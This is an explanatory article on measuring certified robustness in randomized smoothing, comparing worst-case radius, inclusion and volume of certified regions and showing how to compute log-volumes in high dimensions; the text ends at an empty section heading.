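# Measuring robustness by the volume of certified regions in randomized smoothing

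## How randomized smoothing certifies a region around an input

Randomized smoothing is a machine-learning method that turns an ordinary classifier into one that can certify a region around each input. An attacker who changes the input but stays inside that region provably cannot change the predicted class. Researchers judge such methods largely by the size of these regions. When every region was a ball, they could compare sizes by radius. Newer methods certify stretched or unbounded shapes that have no single natural radius, so researchers who work on those methods measure volume instead.

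### Attacks and proofs

Image classifiers that do well on ordinary test images often fail on images that someone has deliberately altered. An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change δ to an input x that makes the classifier assign x + δ to a wrong class, although a person sees no difference between the two images. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates the scale of these changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1 can change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

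Many defences against such attacks are empirical. An engineer trains the network on perturbed images, runs known attacks against it and reports how often they fail, but a better attack can overturn the result. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference that were meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the network but had no proof that they could. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which spoil the slope information that attack algorithms follow, and the paper presents attacks that get round this obstacle.

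A certified defence instead supplies a proof that no perturbation inside a stated set changes the prediction, whatever method the attacker uses. Such proofs are hard to obtain for large networks. According to Cohen and colleagues, as of 2019 no exact verification method had scaled past networks of about 100,000 activations, and smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had made work on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Smoothing scales because the proof requires no knowledge of the network's internals, only running the network many times.

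### From the base classifier to the smoothed classifier

The construction starts from a *base classifier* f, which can be any function that maps an input with d coordinates to a class. The user picks a noise level σ and adds to every coordinate of x an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The base classifier labels the noisy copy. Over all possible draws of the noise, f returns each class with some probability, and the *smoothed classifier* g returns the class with the highest one:

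g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, and the base classifier may remain as fragile as before. The base classifier must still label noisy images well, so Cohen and colleagues train it on images with the same noise added.

Write p_A for the probability of the winning class A, and suppose it exceeds one half. Then g returns A at every x + δ for which δ is shorter than

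R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, which converts a probability back to a value of z. Since Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, the radius is zero when p_A = 0.5, and it grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

If σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.98, then Φ⁻¹(0.98) is about 2.05 and R is about 0.51. Within that distance, an attacker can change one pixel by about 131 levels, or 100 pixels by about 13 levels each, without altering the prediction. The noise is much longer than R. On CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour images with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 0.25 × √3,072, or about 14.

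The formula comes from a worst-case argument. Moving x by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The only fact available about f is that it assigns a share p_A of the original cloud to class A, so the proof looks for the base classifier that has this share and loses the most votes when the cloud moves. An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about optimal statistical tests, identifies it: f splits the input space with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. After the move, this worst classifier still assigns to A a share of

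Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. The share exceeds one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 can pull the vote for A from 0.98 down to about 0.80, and one of length 0.51 can pull it down to one half.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius that can be certified from p_A alone. For every δ longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same p_A whose smoothed version changes its prediction at x + δ. The region certified with Gaussian noise is therefore exactly a ball, and its radius depends on f only through p_A. The region where a particular g keeps the same prediction can be larger and have any shape. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the *robust radius*, the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, from the *certified radius*, a lower bound on that distance.

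A more general formula also uses the probability p_B of the runner-up class: R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Setting p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, gives back the binary formula. The general formula can certify a positive radius even when p_A is below one half, which happens when many classes share the vote. But Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that it needs confidence bounds that hold for several classes at once, and the standard correction divides the permitted error among all the classes, which loosens every bound.

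### Estimating the probability by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. The standard procedure estimates it:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of x, run the base classifier on each, and take the most frequent class as the guess for A.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many of them the base classifier assigns to A.
3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound on p_A, with a probability of at most α = 0.001 that the true value lies below the bound.
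4. If the bound exceeds one half, return A together with the radius that the bound gives. Otherwise abstain, which means returning neither a class nor a radius.

The second step draws fresh samples so that the choice of class is independent of the data used to compute the bound. For each input, the procedure has at most probability α of returning a radius within which g is not constant, so with α = 0.001 a smoothing certificate holds with 99.9% confidence.

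The number of samples strongly affects the radius. Suppose that 98% of the noisy copies vote for A and σ = 0.25. With 100,000 samples, the lower bound on A's probability is about 0.979 and the radius is 0.51. With only 100 samples, the bound drops to about 0.89 and the radius to 0.31. The radius is finite even if every copy votes for A. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) puts the maximum at about 3.8σ for 100,000 samples, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25.

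All this sampling takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on 2019 hardware, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 ImageNet images at over 1,500 GPU-hours. Prediction without a certificate takes much less computation, since 100 samples are usually enough to identify the winning class. With 100 samples, the ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of inputs, compared with 1% with 10,000.

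The count in the second step must include every noisy copy. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) considers systems that discard some copies before the vote. If a system discards 90% of the copies and one class wins 90% of the rest, the probability used in the Gaussian proof is 0.09. Putting 0.9 into the formula instead can give a ball inside which the prediction changes.

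### Balls in three norms

So far the length of a perturbation has meant its Euclidean length. A *norm* is a rule for measuring length, and this literature mostly uses three. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. The ball of radius r in a norm is the set of perturbations whose length in that norm is at most r. In two dimensions the ℓ1 ball is a diamond, the ℓ2 ball a disc and the ℓ∞ ball a square.

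Different noise distributions suit different norms. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, collect the known formulas for the binary case, among them these:

| Noise added to each coordinate | Ball | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation σ | ℓ2 | σΦ⁻¹(p_A) |
| Gaussian, standard deviation σ | ℓ∞ | σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d |
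| Laplace, scale λ | ℓ1 | −λ log(2(1 − p_A)) |
| Uniform between −λ and λ | ℓ1 | 2λ(p_A − ½) |
| Uniform between −λ and λ | ℓ∞ | 2λ(1 − (3/2 − p_A)^(1/d)) |

For ℓ1, researchers earlier used Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, but uniform noise later gave better results. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) certified 59% of CIFAR-10 test images at ℓ1 radius 1 with uniform noise, compared with 39% with Laplace noise. On ImageNet, the figures were 49% and 40%.

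Certifying robustness in the ℓ∞ norm is much harder. The usual certificate divides the Gaussian ℓ2 radius by √d, because an ℓ∞ ball of that radius just fits inside the ℓ2 ball. The radius of 0.51 in the example above shrinks to about 0.009 on CIFAR-10, a little over two brightness levels per pixel, and to a third of one level on an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 coordinates. A better choice of noise would help little. Blum and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, found that dividing by √d is already almost optimal, and Yang and colleagues proved a limit of the same order for any smoothing method that uses only the label probabilities.

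### Summarizing radii over a test set

Each certificate covers one input, so comparing methods requires a measure over a whole test set. *Certified accuracy* at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Abstentions count as failures. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at ℓ2 radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3, choosing the best noise level σ for each radius. More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers ordinary accuracy, which was 67% for the classifier used at radius 0.5 and 44% for the one used at radius 3.

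Certified accuracy is a curve over the radius r, and the curves of two models can cross. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, Zhai and colleagues compared their training method, MACER, with an earlier one based on adversarial training. MACER led by 59% to 57% at radius 0.5 but trailed by 43% to 47% at radius 0.75. Both scored zero at radius 1 because that radius is above the sampling ceiling of 0.95. To rank such models, they used the *average certified radius*, which is the mean certified radius over the test set, counting each misclassified input as zero. It equals the area under the curve, and was 0.556 for MACER and 0.538 for the earlier method.

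That average became a common measure of robustness, but Sun and colleagues argue that the field should abandon it because Φ⁻¹ rises so steeply near 1 that easy inputs dominate the mean. With σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. They construct a balanced two-class example in which one classifier always returns the same class and is right half the time, while the other correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input. With 50 samples per input, the constant classifier has the higher average radius, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100 samples it has the lower one, 0.750 against 0.756, and from 200 onwards it has the higher one again. They would prefer to see the whole distribution of p_A over the test set. That is sound advice for classifiers smoothed with the same noise, since equal values of p_A then mean equal radii.

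### Regions without a common radius

Certified accuracy and average certified radius are comparable between methods only if the methods certify the same kind of ball, because balls of the same radius in different norms can be very different sets. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 contains the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 and has corners 55 units from its centre. The ℓ1 ball of radius 1 also extends 1 unit along each axis, but the largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside it has a radius of only 1/√3072 ≈ 0.018. An ℓ1 certificate of radius 1 and an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 therefore each cover perturbations that the other misses, so their radii alone do not show which certificate is stronger.

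A certified ball can extend only to the nearest decision boundary, even if the prediction is safe much further out in most other directions. Reporting only a radius leaves out even more when the certified region is not a ball. *Anisotropic* smoothing, which adds different amounts of noise to different coordinates, certifies stretched regions such as ellipsoids. One can still report the *worst-case radius*, the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the region. Hong and colleagues show that it equals the isotropic radius formula multiplied by the smallest of the coordinates' noise scales. But an ellipse with half-axes of 0.5 and 5 then scores the same as a disc of radius 0.5, despite having ten times the area. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) certifies a cylinder that extends infinitely in some directions, but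 the worst-case radius does not measure its extent in those directions.

If one certified region contains another, the larger region is the stronger certificate. But regions from different methods often overlap without either containing the other. In *ANCER*, Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) ask how to compare two certified regions of any shape by assigning a number to each.

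## What volume says about robustness and what it leaves out

The three common ways to compare two certified regions around the same input are by their worst-case radii, by whether either contains the other, and by their volumes. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions, and in high dimensions the differences become extreme.

### When one region contains the other

Eiras and colleagues first compare certificates by containment. If two classifiers predict the same class at an input x, with certified regions R₁ and R₂, the first has a *superior certificate* when R₁ contains R₂ and is strictly larger. This certificate is better at x whatever attack one expects.

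An ellipsoid contains a ball with the same centre exactly when the ellipsoid's shortest half-axis is at least as long as the ball's radius, and the ball contains the ellipsoid exactly when the radius is at least as long as the longest half-axis. If the radius lies between these two lengths, neither region contains the other, so the definition doesn't rank them.

Volume ranks any two regions that have finite volume. If one region contains another, it has at least as much volume and at least as large a worst-case radius. The two measures can therefore rank a pair of regions in opposite orders only when neither region contains the other.

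Such pairs occur in practice. Eiras and colleagues compared ANCER, which fits an ellipsoid to each input by maximizing the ellipsoid's volume, with two methods that certify balls. On CIFAR-10, with a network trained by the method of Cohen and colleagues, the ellipsoid had at least the volume of both balls on 93% of test inputs, but its worst-case radius matched or exceeded both radii on only 83%. With a network trained by MACER, the figures were 69% and 50%. On the inputs that make up the difference, the ellipsoid has at least the volume of the larger ball but does not contain it.

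### The origin of volume as an objective

The use of volume goes back to work on ordinary networks without smoothing. Earlier methods for such networks certified an ℓ∞ ball, which allows every pixel to change by the same amount. In *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Liu, Tomioka and Cevher gave each coordinate j its own limit ε_j, which turns the region into a box. They then searched for the box with the largest product

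ε₁ × ε₂ × … × ε_d

on which they could still prove that the network's prediction stays the same. This product is the volume of the box up to a constant factor of 2^d. In practice, they maximized the sum of the logarithms of the limits, which has the same solution and is numerically more stable. If all the limits have to be equal, the problem reduces to the older one of finding the largest ℓ∞ ball.

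To compare a box with a ball, Liu and colleagues took the geometric mean of the box's limits, the d-th root of their product. One of their tests used a network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. After ordinary training, using a separate limit for each pixel raised the average bound by 13%, from 0.0309 to 0.0350. After training on attacked images, it almost tripled the average bound, from 0.0507 to 0.1404. They attribute this to the second network relying on fewer pixels, which lets the box extend far along the others with little effect on the output.

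The limits also show where a network is sensitive. In a network trained on attacked images to distinguish 1s from 7s, the tight limits lay near the top of the image, where a 7 has a horizontal stroke and a 1 does not. But Liu and colleagues pointed out that a box with more volume need not have a larger limit on every coordinate. Maximizing volume can extend some limits while reducing others.

### Equal volumes with different weak directions

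A certified region can have a larger volume than another but a smaller worst-case radius. In two dimensions, an ellipse with half-axes of 0.1 and 0.9 has an area of π × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.28, and a disc of radius 0.2 has an area of π × 0.2² ≈ 0.13. The ellipse has more than twice the area, but its worst-case radius is 0.1, half that of the disc. It covers a perturbation of 0.5 along its long axis, which the disc does not, but misses a perturbation of 0.15 along its short axis that the disc covers.

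The ellipse extends further than the disc only in directions within about 29 degrees of its long axis. In the other two thirds of directions, the disc extends further, despite its smaller area.

In d dimensions, the volume of an ellipsoid is proportional to the product of its half-axes. Start with a ball of radius a in an even number of dimensions, double half of the axes and halve the others. The product changes by a factor of

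2^(d/2) × (1/2)^(d/2) = 1,

so the volume stays the same, while the worst-case radius falls from a to a/2. Replacing 2 by a larger factor k gives a worst-case radius of a/k, again at the same volume. A given volume therefore guarantees no worst-case radius at all. The reverse guarantee does exist, since a region with worst-case radius r has at least the volume of a ball of radius r.

A single short axis is even easier to miss when comparing volumes. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, halving one semi-axis of a ball halves its volume, but lengthening each of the other 3,071 by 0.023% restores it.

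Volume depends on the d-th power of a region's extent, averaged over all directions. When d is in the thousands, a few long directions outweigh a very large number of short ones. For example, doubling half the axes of a ball of radius a and halving the rest gives an ellipsoid with the same volume, but it extends only about 0.69a in a typical random direction.

The ellipsoid's longest half-axis is four times its shortest, which is realistic, since Eiras and colleagues found ratios of up to five for some inputs in one CIFAR-10 experiment. In their optimization, they also try to keep the shortest half-axis at least as long as the radius of the best ball found for the same input, so that the added volume doesn't come with less certified robustness in some direction.

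### What a near-optimal radius misses

Pfrommer and colleagues call volume "the natural scalar measure" for the size of anisotropic regions, and cite three works that use it, the earliest by Liu and colleagues. One practical reason to use volume is that the cylinder Pfrommer and colleagues certify has no obvious radius. A more fundamental reason to look beyond the radius is that a certificate can have a near-optimal radius and still cover an arbitrarily small part of the region that is actually safe, as *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) shows.

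The standard certificate uses only p_A, the probability of the winning class at x. Many smoothed classifiers share that value, and a perturbation counts as certified only if it is safe for all of them. The certified region is therefore the intersection of their safe regions. For Gaussian noise, this intersection is the ball of radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose the base classifier has a single flat boundary. Every input on the same side of the boundary as x is safe, so the true safe region is a half-space. The standard certificate is a ball around x that just touches the boundary. Its radius is optimal because any larger ball would cross the boundary, but the ball covers only a finite part of the half-space's infinite volume.

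More information about the smoothed classifier rules out some candidates and enlarges the intersection. Mohapatra and colleagues add the gradient of the winning class's probability at x, which gives the direction in which this probability rises fastest and the rate. The region then depends on p_A, the length of the gradient and the angle between the gradient and the perturbation. It is convex and extends furthest along the gradient. It extends least in the opposite direction, and its extent there is the ℓ2 certified radius.

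For p_A = 0.98 and σ = 0.25, the gradient's length is at most about 0.19, and only a flat boundary reaches this maximum. At the maximum, the only remaining candidate is the true classifier, and Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the certificate then covers the whole half-space. This region has infinite volume, but its radius is still 0.51. If the gradient is zero, solving their equations gives a ball of radius 0.58. So knowing the gradient can raise the radius by at most 13% in this example, however much volume it adds.

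The possible gain is larger when the vote is close. For p_A = 0.6 and the same noise, knowing that the gradient is zero would raise the radius from 0.06 to 0.17.

Estimating the gradient takes many samples because its components are small compared with the sampling noise. Mohapatra and colleagues put the number needed for a useful estimate of the full vector at 10 billion for CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion for ImageNet. They needed only certain norms of the gradient for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii, and estimated these with 200,000 samples per CIFAR-10 image and 1.25 million per ImageNet image.

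In experiments, the ℓ2 radius improved only marginally, but the gains were much larger for the ℓ1 radius and for attacks that change only the red channel of an image. Uniform noise still gave better ℓ1 radii, but it performs poorly for ℓ2, so the new certificate had the best joint performance against several kinds of attack. Higher-order derivatives would enlarge the certified region further. With Gaussian noise, all the derivatives at x together determine the smoothed classifier everywhere. The known limits on ℓ∞ certificates assume that only the label probabilities are available, so they do not apply to methods that use derivatives.

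These results show that a radius can miss most of a safe region, but they do not establish that volume is the right measure of what it misses. Eiras and colleagues note that the enlarged region has no closed form, which rules out a direct comparison of volumes. Volume also cannot distinguish between two unbounded regions, such as a half-space and a cylinder, unless one first restricts both to the feasible inputs.

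### Objections to volume

Volume can mislead when an attacker can make any change up to a given ℓ2 length. The attacker will choose the direction in which the certified region is shortest, and extra volume in other directions does nothing to stop them. The worst-case radius is the right measure against this attacker.

But the choice of norm assumes that the attacker can move equally far in every direction. Suppose instead that an attacker can change the second coordinate of the two-dimensional example by 0.5 but the first by only 0.05. If the ellipse's long axis lies along the second coordinate, the ellipse covers all of these changes and the disc does not, so the disc is the weaker certificate against this attacker despite its larger worst-case radius.

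A second objection is that volume depends on how the coordinates are scaled. Rescaling pixel values from [0, 1] to [0, 255] multiplies every volume on CIFAR-10 by 255^3072, or about 10^7393, so an absolute volume is meaningful only with its units. But a linear change of coordinates multiplies all volumes by the same number, the absolute value of its determinant, so the ratio between two volumes stays the same.

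The worst-case radius is more sensitive to scaling than volume is. In the same example, multiplying the first coordinate by 9 turns the ellipse into a disc of radius 0.9 and the disc into an ellipse with half-axes of 1.8 and 0.2. The ratio of the areas is still 2.25, but the worst-case radii are now 0.9 and 0.2, so their order has reversed. Only a nonlinear change, such as a brightness correction that stretches dark values more than bright ones, can reverse an ordering by volume. If one region contains another, it still does after any invertible change, even a nonlinear one.

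The third objection is harder to answer. Most directions in image space correspond to faint patterns that look like noise. If no attacker or sensor ever produces such perturbations, certifying them adds volume but no practical protection.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use these directions. They computed the principal components of the training images, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. On CIFAR-10, the first 620 of the 3,072 components account for 99% of the variance. They then attacked an undefended network using only the remaining, low-variance directions. This attack succeeded about as often as an unrestricted one when it was allowed to change each pixel by roughly four times as much. People could still easily recognize the altered images. Random perturbations of the same size succeeded far less often.

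An attacker can therefore exploit directions that carry almost no information about the image, and a certificate that covers them removes a real weakness. But the failure of random perturbations also supports part of the objection, because a region can contain many perturbations that would rarely fool the network, and these add as much to its volume as the dangerous ones do.

Volume also depends mostly on the low-variance directions, because there are more of them. Doubling a region's extent along all 2,452 of them raises its volume by 738 orders of magnitude, while doubling it along the 620 directions that carry nearly all the visible content raises it by 187. For sensor errors, the relevant quantity would be the probability that the error falls inside the region. Volume is proportional to that probability only if errors are spread evenly over the possible inputs.

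### Which question each measure answers

| Measure | Question | Pairs left unranked | Ranking after rescaling one coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case radius | Up to what length, in a stated norm, is every perturbation safe? | None with finite radii | Can reverse |
| Inclusion | Can one certificate replace the other without losing any coverage? | Regions that each cover something the other misses | Stays the same |
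| Volume | How much of the input space does the certificate cover? | Regions that both have infinite volume | Stays the same |

A certified region with a large volume can still have a small worst-case radius, so a comparison based on volume should also report that radius. If the possible attacks are known exactly, neither number is necessary. For example, an engineer who knows that an attacker can change only the red channel, and by no more than a given amount, can check directly whether the certified region contains every such change.

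## Computing volumes of simple regions on a readable scale

Most regions that smoothing methods certify are balls in one of the three norms, or stretched versions of these balls, and all of them have exact volume formulas. In thousands of dimensions, the volumes are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic and hard to interpret, so researchers usually compute the logarithm of the volume and convert it into a length.

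### One formula for balls and stretched balls

In d dimensions, a ball of radius r has the following volume:

| Norm | Volume | Area when d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (2r)^d / d! | 2r² |
| ℓ2 | π^(d/2) r^d / Γ(d/2 + 1) | πr² |
| ℓ∞ | (2r)^d | 4r² |

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. For a whole number n, Γ(n + 1) = n!.

Anisotropic noise stretches these shapes. Stretching one coordinate by some factor multiplies the volume by the same factor, so r^d becomes the product of the half-axes a₁a₂…a_d. The ℓ2 ball becomes an ellipsoid, the ℓ∞ ball (a cube) becomes a box, and the ℓ1 ball becomes a *generalized cross-polytope*, for which Eiras and colleagues give the volume 2^d a₁a₂…a_d / d!.

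Hong and colleagues cover all these cases with one formula. They consider the *super-ellipsoid*, the set of perturbations δ for which the sum of |δ_i/a_i|^p over all coordinates is at most 1. Its volume is

V = 2^d × Γ(1 + 1/p)^d / Γ(1 + d/p) × a₁a₂…a_d.

For p = 1, the numerator's gamma factor is 1 and the denominator is d!, which gives the volume of a cross-polytope. For p = 2, Γ(3/2) = √π/2, so the powers of 2 cancel and the formula gives the volume of an ellipsoid. As p approaches infinity, both gamma factors approach 1 and the formula gives the volume of a box.

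The formula generalizes to regions in which each coordinate has its own exponent p_i. The factor Γ(1 + 1/p)^d becomes the product of Γ(1 + 1/p_i) over the coordinates, and d/p becomes the sum of the 1/p_i. In three dimensions with half-axes of 1, exponents of 2, 2 and ∞ give a volume of 2π, which is correct for a cylinder of radius 1 and height 2.

If the axes are rotated, the product of the noise scales becomes the determinant of a matrix, and the notation can mislead. Eiras and colleagues write Σ for the covariance matrix of the noise, whose diagonal entries are the squared scales σ_i², so the product of the scales is the square root of the determinant of Σ. Hong and colleagues also call their Σ a covariance matrix, but its diagonal entries are the scales σ_i, so the product is the determinant. With every scale at 0.5 on CIFAR-10, mixing up the two conventions shifts the result by 925 orders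 of magnitude.

### Computing the logarithm

Standard double-precision numbers range from about 10^−324 to 10^308. For a ball of radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, r^d is about 10^−925, which a computer rounds to zero, while Γ(1537) is about 10^4229, which overflows. A program that evaluates the formula directly returns a volume of zero for practically every ℓ2 certificate.

Adding logarithms avoids both problems. The *log-volume* L is the base-10 logarithm of the volume:

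L = [d ln 2 + d ln Γ(1 + 1/p) − ln Γ(1 + d/p) + ln a₁ + … + ln a_d] / ln 10.

Computing Γ first and then taking its logarithm would still overflow, so the program must call a log-gamma function, such as `lgamma` in Python's `math` module. If the base-10 log-volumes of two regions differ by 1, one region has ten times the volume of the other.

For the unit ℓ2 ball on CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, the first two terms add up to 1,536 ln π ≈ 1,758.3, and ln Γ(1,537) ≈ 9,738.1. The difference is −7,979.8, and dividing by ln 10 ≈ 2.3026 gives L ≈ −3,465.6. Pfrommer and colleagues use the same constant, approximately 3,465.

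For the unit ℓ1 ball, 3,072 ln 2 ≈ 2,129.3 and ln(3,072!) ≈ 21,601.4. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by ln 10 gives L ≈ −8,456.6. The unit ℓ∞ ball has side 2, so L = 3,072 log₁₀ 2 ≈ 924.8.

Changing the radius from 1 to r adds d log₁₀ r to the log-volume, so an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 has a log-volume of about −4,390. Radii between 0.505 and 0.515 all round to 0.51, but the log-volume changes by 26 over that range, so it should be computed from the unrounded radius.

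### Why the volume of a ball collapses

Adding two coordinates to an ℓ2 ball multiplies its volume by 2πr²/d, where d is the new number of dimensions. For r = 1, this factor exceeds 1 only up to d = 6. The volume of the unit ball peaks at about 5.26 in five dimensions, then falls to 0.026 in 20 dimensions and about 2 × 10^−40 in 100. At d = 3,072, adding the last two coordinates divides the volume by 489. A larger radius only delays the decline, because d eventually exceeds 2πr².

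This decay is called factorial because the gamma function in the denominator grows like a factorial, faster than any fixed number raised to the power d. The ℓ1 ball shrinks even faster, since going from d − 1 to d dimensions multiplies its volume by 2r/d. For the ℓ∞ ball, the factor is 2r in every dimension.

The difference comes from how each norm limits the coordinates. In an ℓ2 ball of radius r, the squared changes sum to at most r², so every additional coordinate leaves less for the others. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the root-mean-square change per coordinate is at most 0.009. In an ℓ∞ ball, each coordinate can change by up to r, regardless of how many coordinates there are.

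A certified radius that grew with the dimension could offset the decay. *Dimension-free estimates on distances between subsets of volume ε* (2023) gives the radius of a Euclidean ball of volume 1 as

Γ(d/2 + 1)^(1/d) / √π ≈ √(d/(2πe)),

so the radius would have to grow in proportion to √d just to keep the volume constant.

### Limits on the certified radius

With a fixed noise level, the radius cannot grow like that. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, with a continuous, symmetric distribution and standard deviation σ. If p_A is at least one half, the largest ℓp radius that can be certified from p_A and the runner-up's probability p_B is at most

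σ / (2√2 d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

For ℓ2, the exponent of d is zero, so the limit is the same in every dimension. With p_A = 0.98 and p_B = 0.02, the limit is 5σ, and the Gaussian certificate already reaches 2.05σ. For ℓ∞, the limit falls in proportion to 1/√d.

The proof uses a base classifier that looks only at the sum of the coordinates. Independent noise partly cancels in this sum, so its standard deviation is only σ√d. An attacker who adds the same small amount ε to every coordinate shifts the sum by εd, so an ε proportional to σ/√d is enough to change the prediction. This perturbation has ℓ2 length ε√d, which does not depend on the dimension, and ℓ∞ length ε, which shrinks as d grows.

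The volume formula for the ℓ∞ cube contains no factorial, but the cube loses this apparent advantage because its certified half-side shrinks like 1/√d and the volume scales with the d-th power of the half-side. On CIFAR-10, the largest ℓ∞ cube inside a Gaussian ℓ2 certificate has a volume 966 orders of magnitude smaller than that of the ℓ2 ball.

Uniform noise has stricter limits. If each coordinate's noise is uniform between −b and b, Kumar and colleagues show that the certified ℓp radius stays below 2b/d^(1 − 1/p). This limit does not depend on d for ℓ1, but falls as 1/√d for ℓ2.

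For noise spread uniformly over an ℓ1 ball of radius b, the limit is 2b/d in every norm, and the proof uses the volume formula. If the ball moves by ε along one axis, the overlap between its old and new positions fits inside an ℓ1 ball of radius b − ε/2, so it contains at most a fraction (1 − ε/(2b))^d of the original volume. In high dimensions, a shift of less than 2b/d suffices to put half of the volume outside the overlap. Some base classifier then changes its vote enough to break the certificate.

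Other results drop the assumption of independent coordinates. Blum and colleagues show that certifying a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier requires noise whose variance grows at least in proportion to d in 99% of the coordinates. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates an ℓ2 bound by Wu and colleagues for any continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about the origin. The bound is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains roughly a fraction p_A of the noise. The paper concludes that the bound shrinks as d grows. But for Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, the ball's radius grows like σ√d, so the bound stays close to 5σ and agrees with the result of Kumar and colleagues.

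These limits do not settle whether σ can grow with the dimension. Cohen and colleagues argued that it can for images, because averaging neighbouring pixels of a high-resolution image removes much of the noise. If σ could grow like √d at the same p_A, the ℓ2 radius would grow fast enough to offset the factorial decay.

Kumar and colleagues tested a related effect by training classifiers on CIFAR-10 at 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels. At a fixed noise level, p_A tended to rise with resolution, and the ℓ2 radius rose with it. They call this setting artificial because people usually collect larger images for tasks that smaller ones cannot support. ImageNet has 49 times as many coordinates as CIFAR-10, yet at σ = 0.25 its certified ℓ2 radius was not substantially larger. A ball of radius 0.5 has a log-volume of about −4,390 on CIFAR-10 and about −342,200 on ImageNet.

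Changing the shape of the noise did not help either. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, p_A depended on the noise's standard deviation and hardly at all on its distribution.

### The proxy radius and its missing constant

Eiras and colleagues avoid such numbers by reporting a *proxy radius*, the same geometric mean of half-axes that Liu and colleagues used for boxes:

proxy radius = (a₁a₂…a_d)^(1/d).

The proxy radius is the exponential of the average logarithm of the half-axes. Doubling half of a ball's half-axes and halving the rest leaves both the volume and the proxy radius unchanged.

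Hong and colleagues use the same quantity and call it the *Alternative Lebesgue Measure* (ALM), after the mathematical term for volume. They start from the super-ellipsoid formula, drop the factor that depends only on p and d, and take the d-th root because the d-th power of the radius causes numerical problems. They note that the result is never smaller than the worst-case radius and equals it for isotropic noise.

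The proxy radius is not a certified radius. An ellipse with half-axes of 0.5 and 5 has a proxy radius of about 1.58, but a disc of that radius extends beyond the ellipse along its short axis. Hong and colleagues describe ALM as an auxiliary measure that gives no formal guarantee. Yet their formula for certified accuracy at a given ALM requires the prediction to be constant on the whole ℓp ball of that radius, which an anisotropic certificate does not prove.

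Dropping the constant does not affect comparisons between regions with the same norm and dimension, and Hong and colleagues restrict the comparison to that case. The constant does matter between norms. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ1 region and an ℓ2 region that both have a proxy radius of 1 have log-volumes of about −8,457 and −3,466, so their volumes differ by about 4,991 orders of magnitude.

The paper's list of ALM formulas includes two certificates that can have the same proxy radius even though one contains the other. For Gaussian noise, the ALM formula is identical for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 guarantees. With equal noise scales, both regions are balls of radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and the ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball.

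### The equivalent radius

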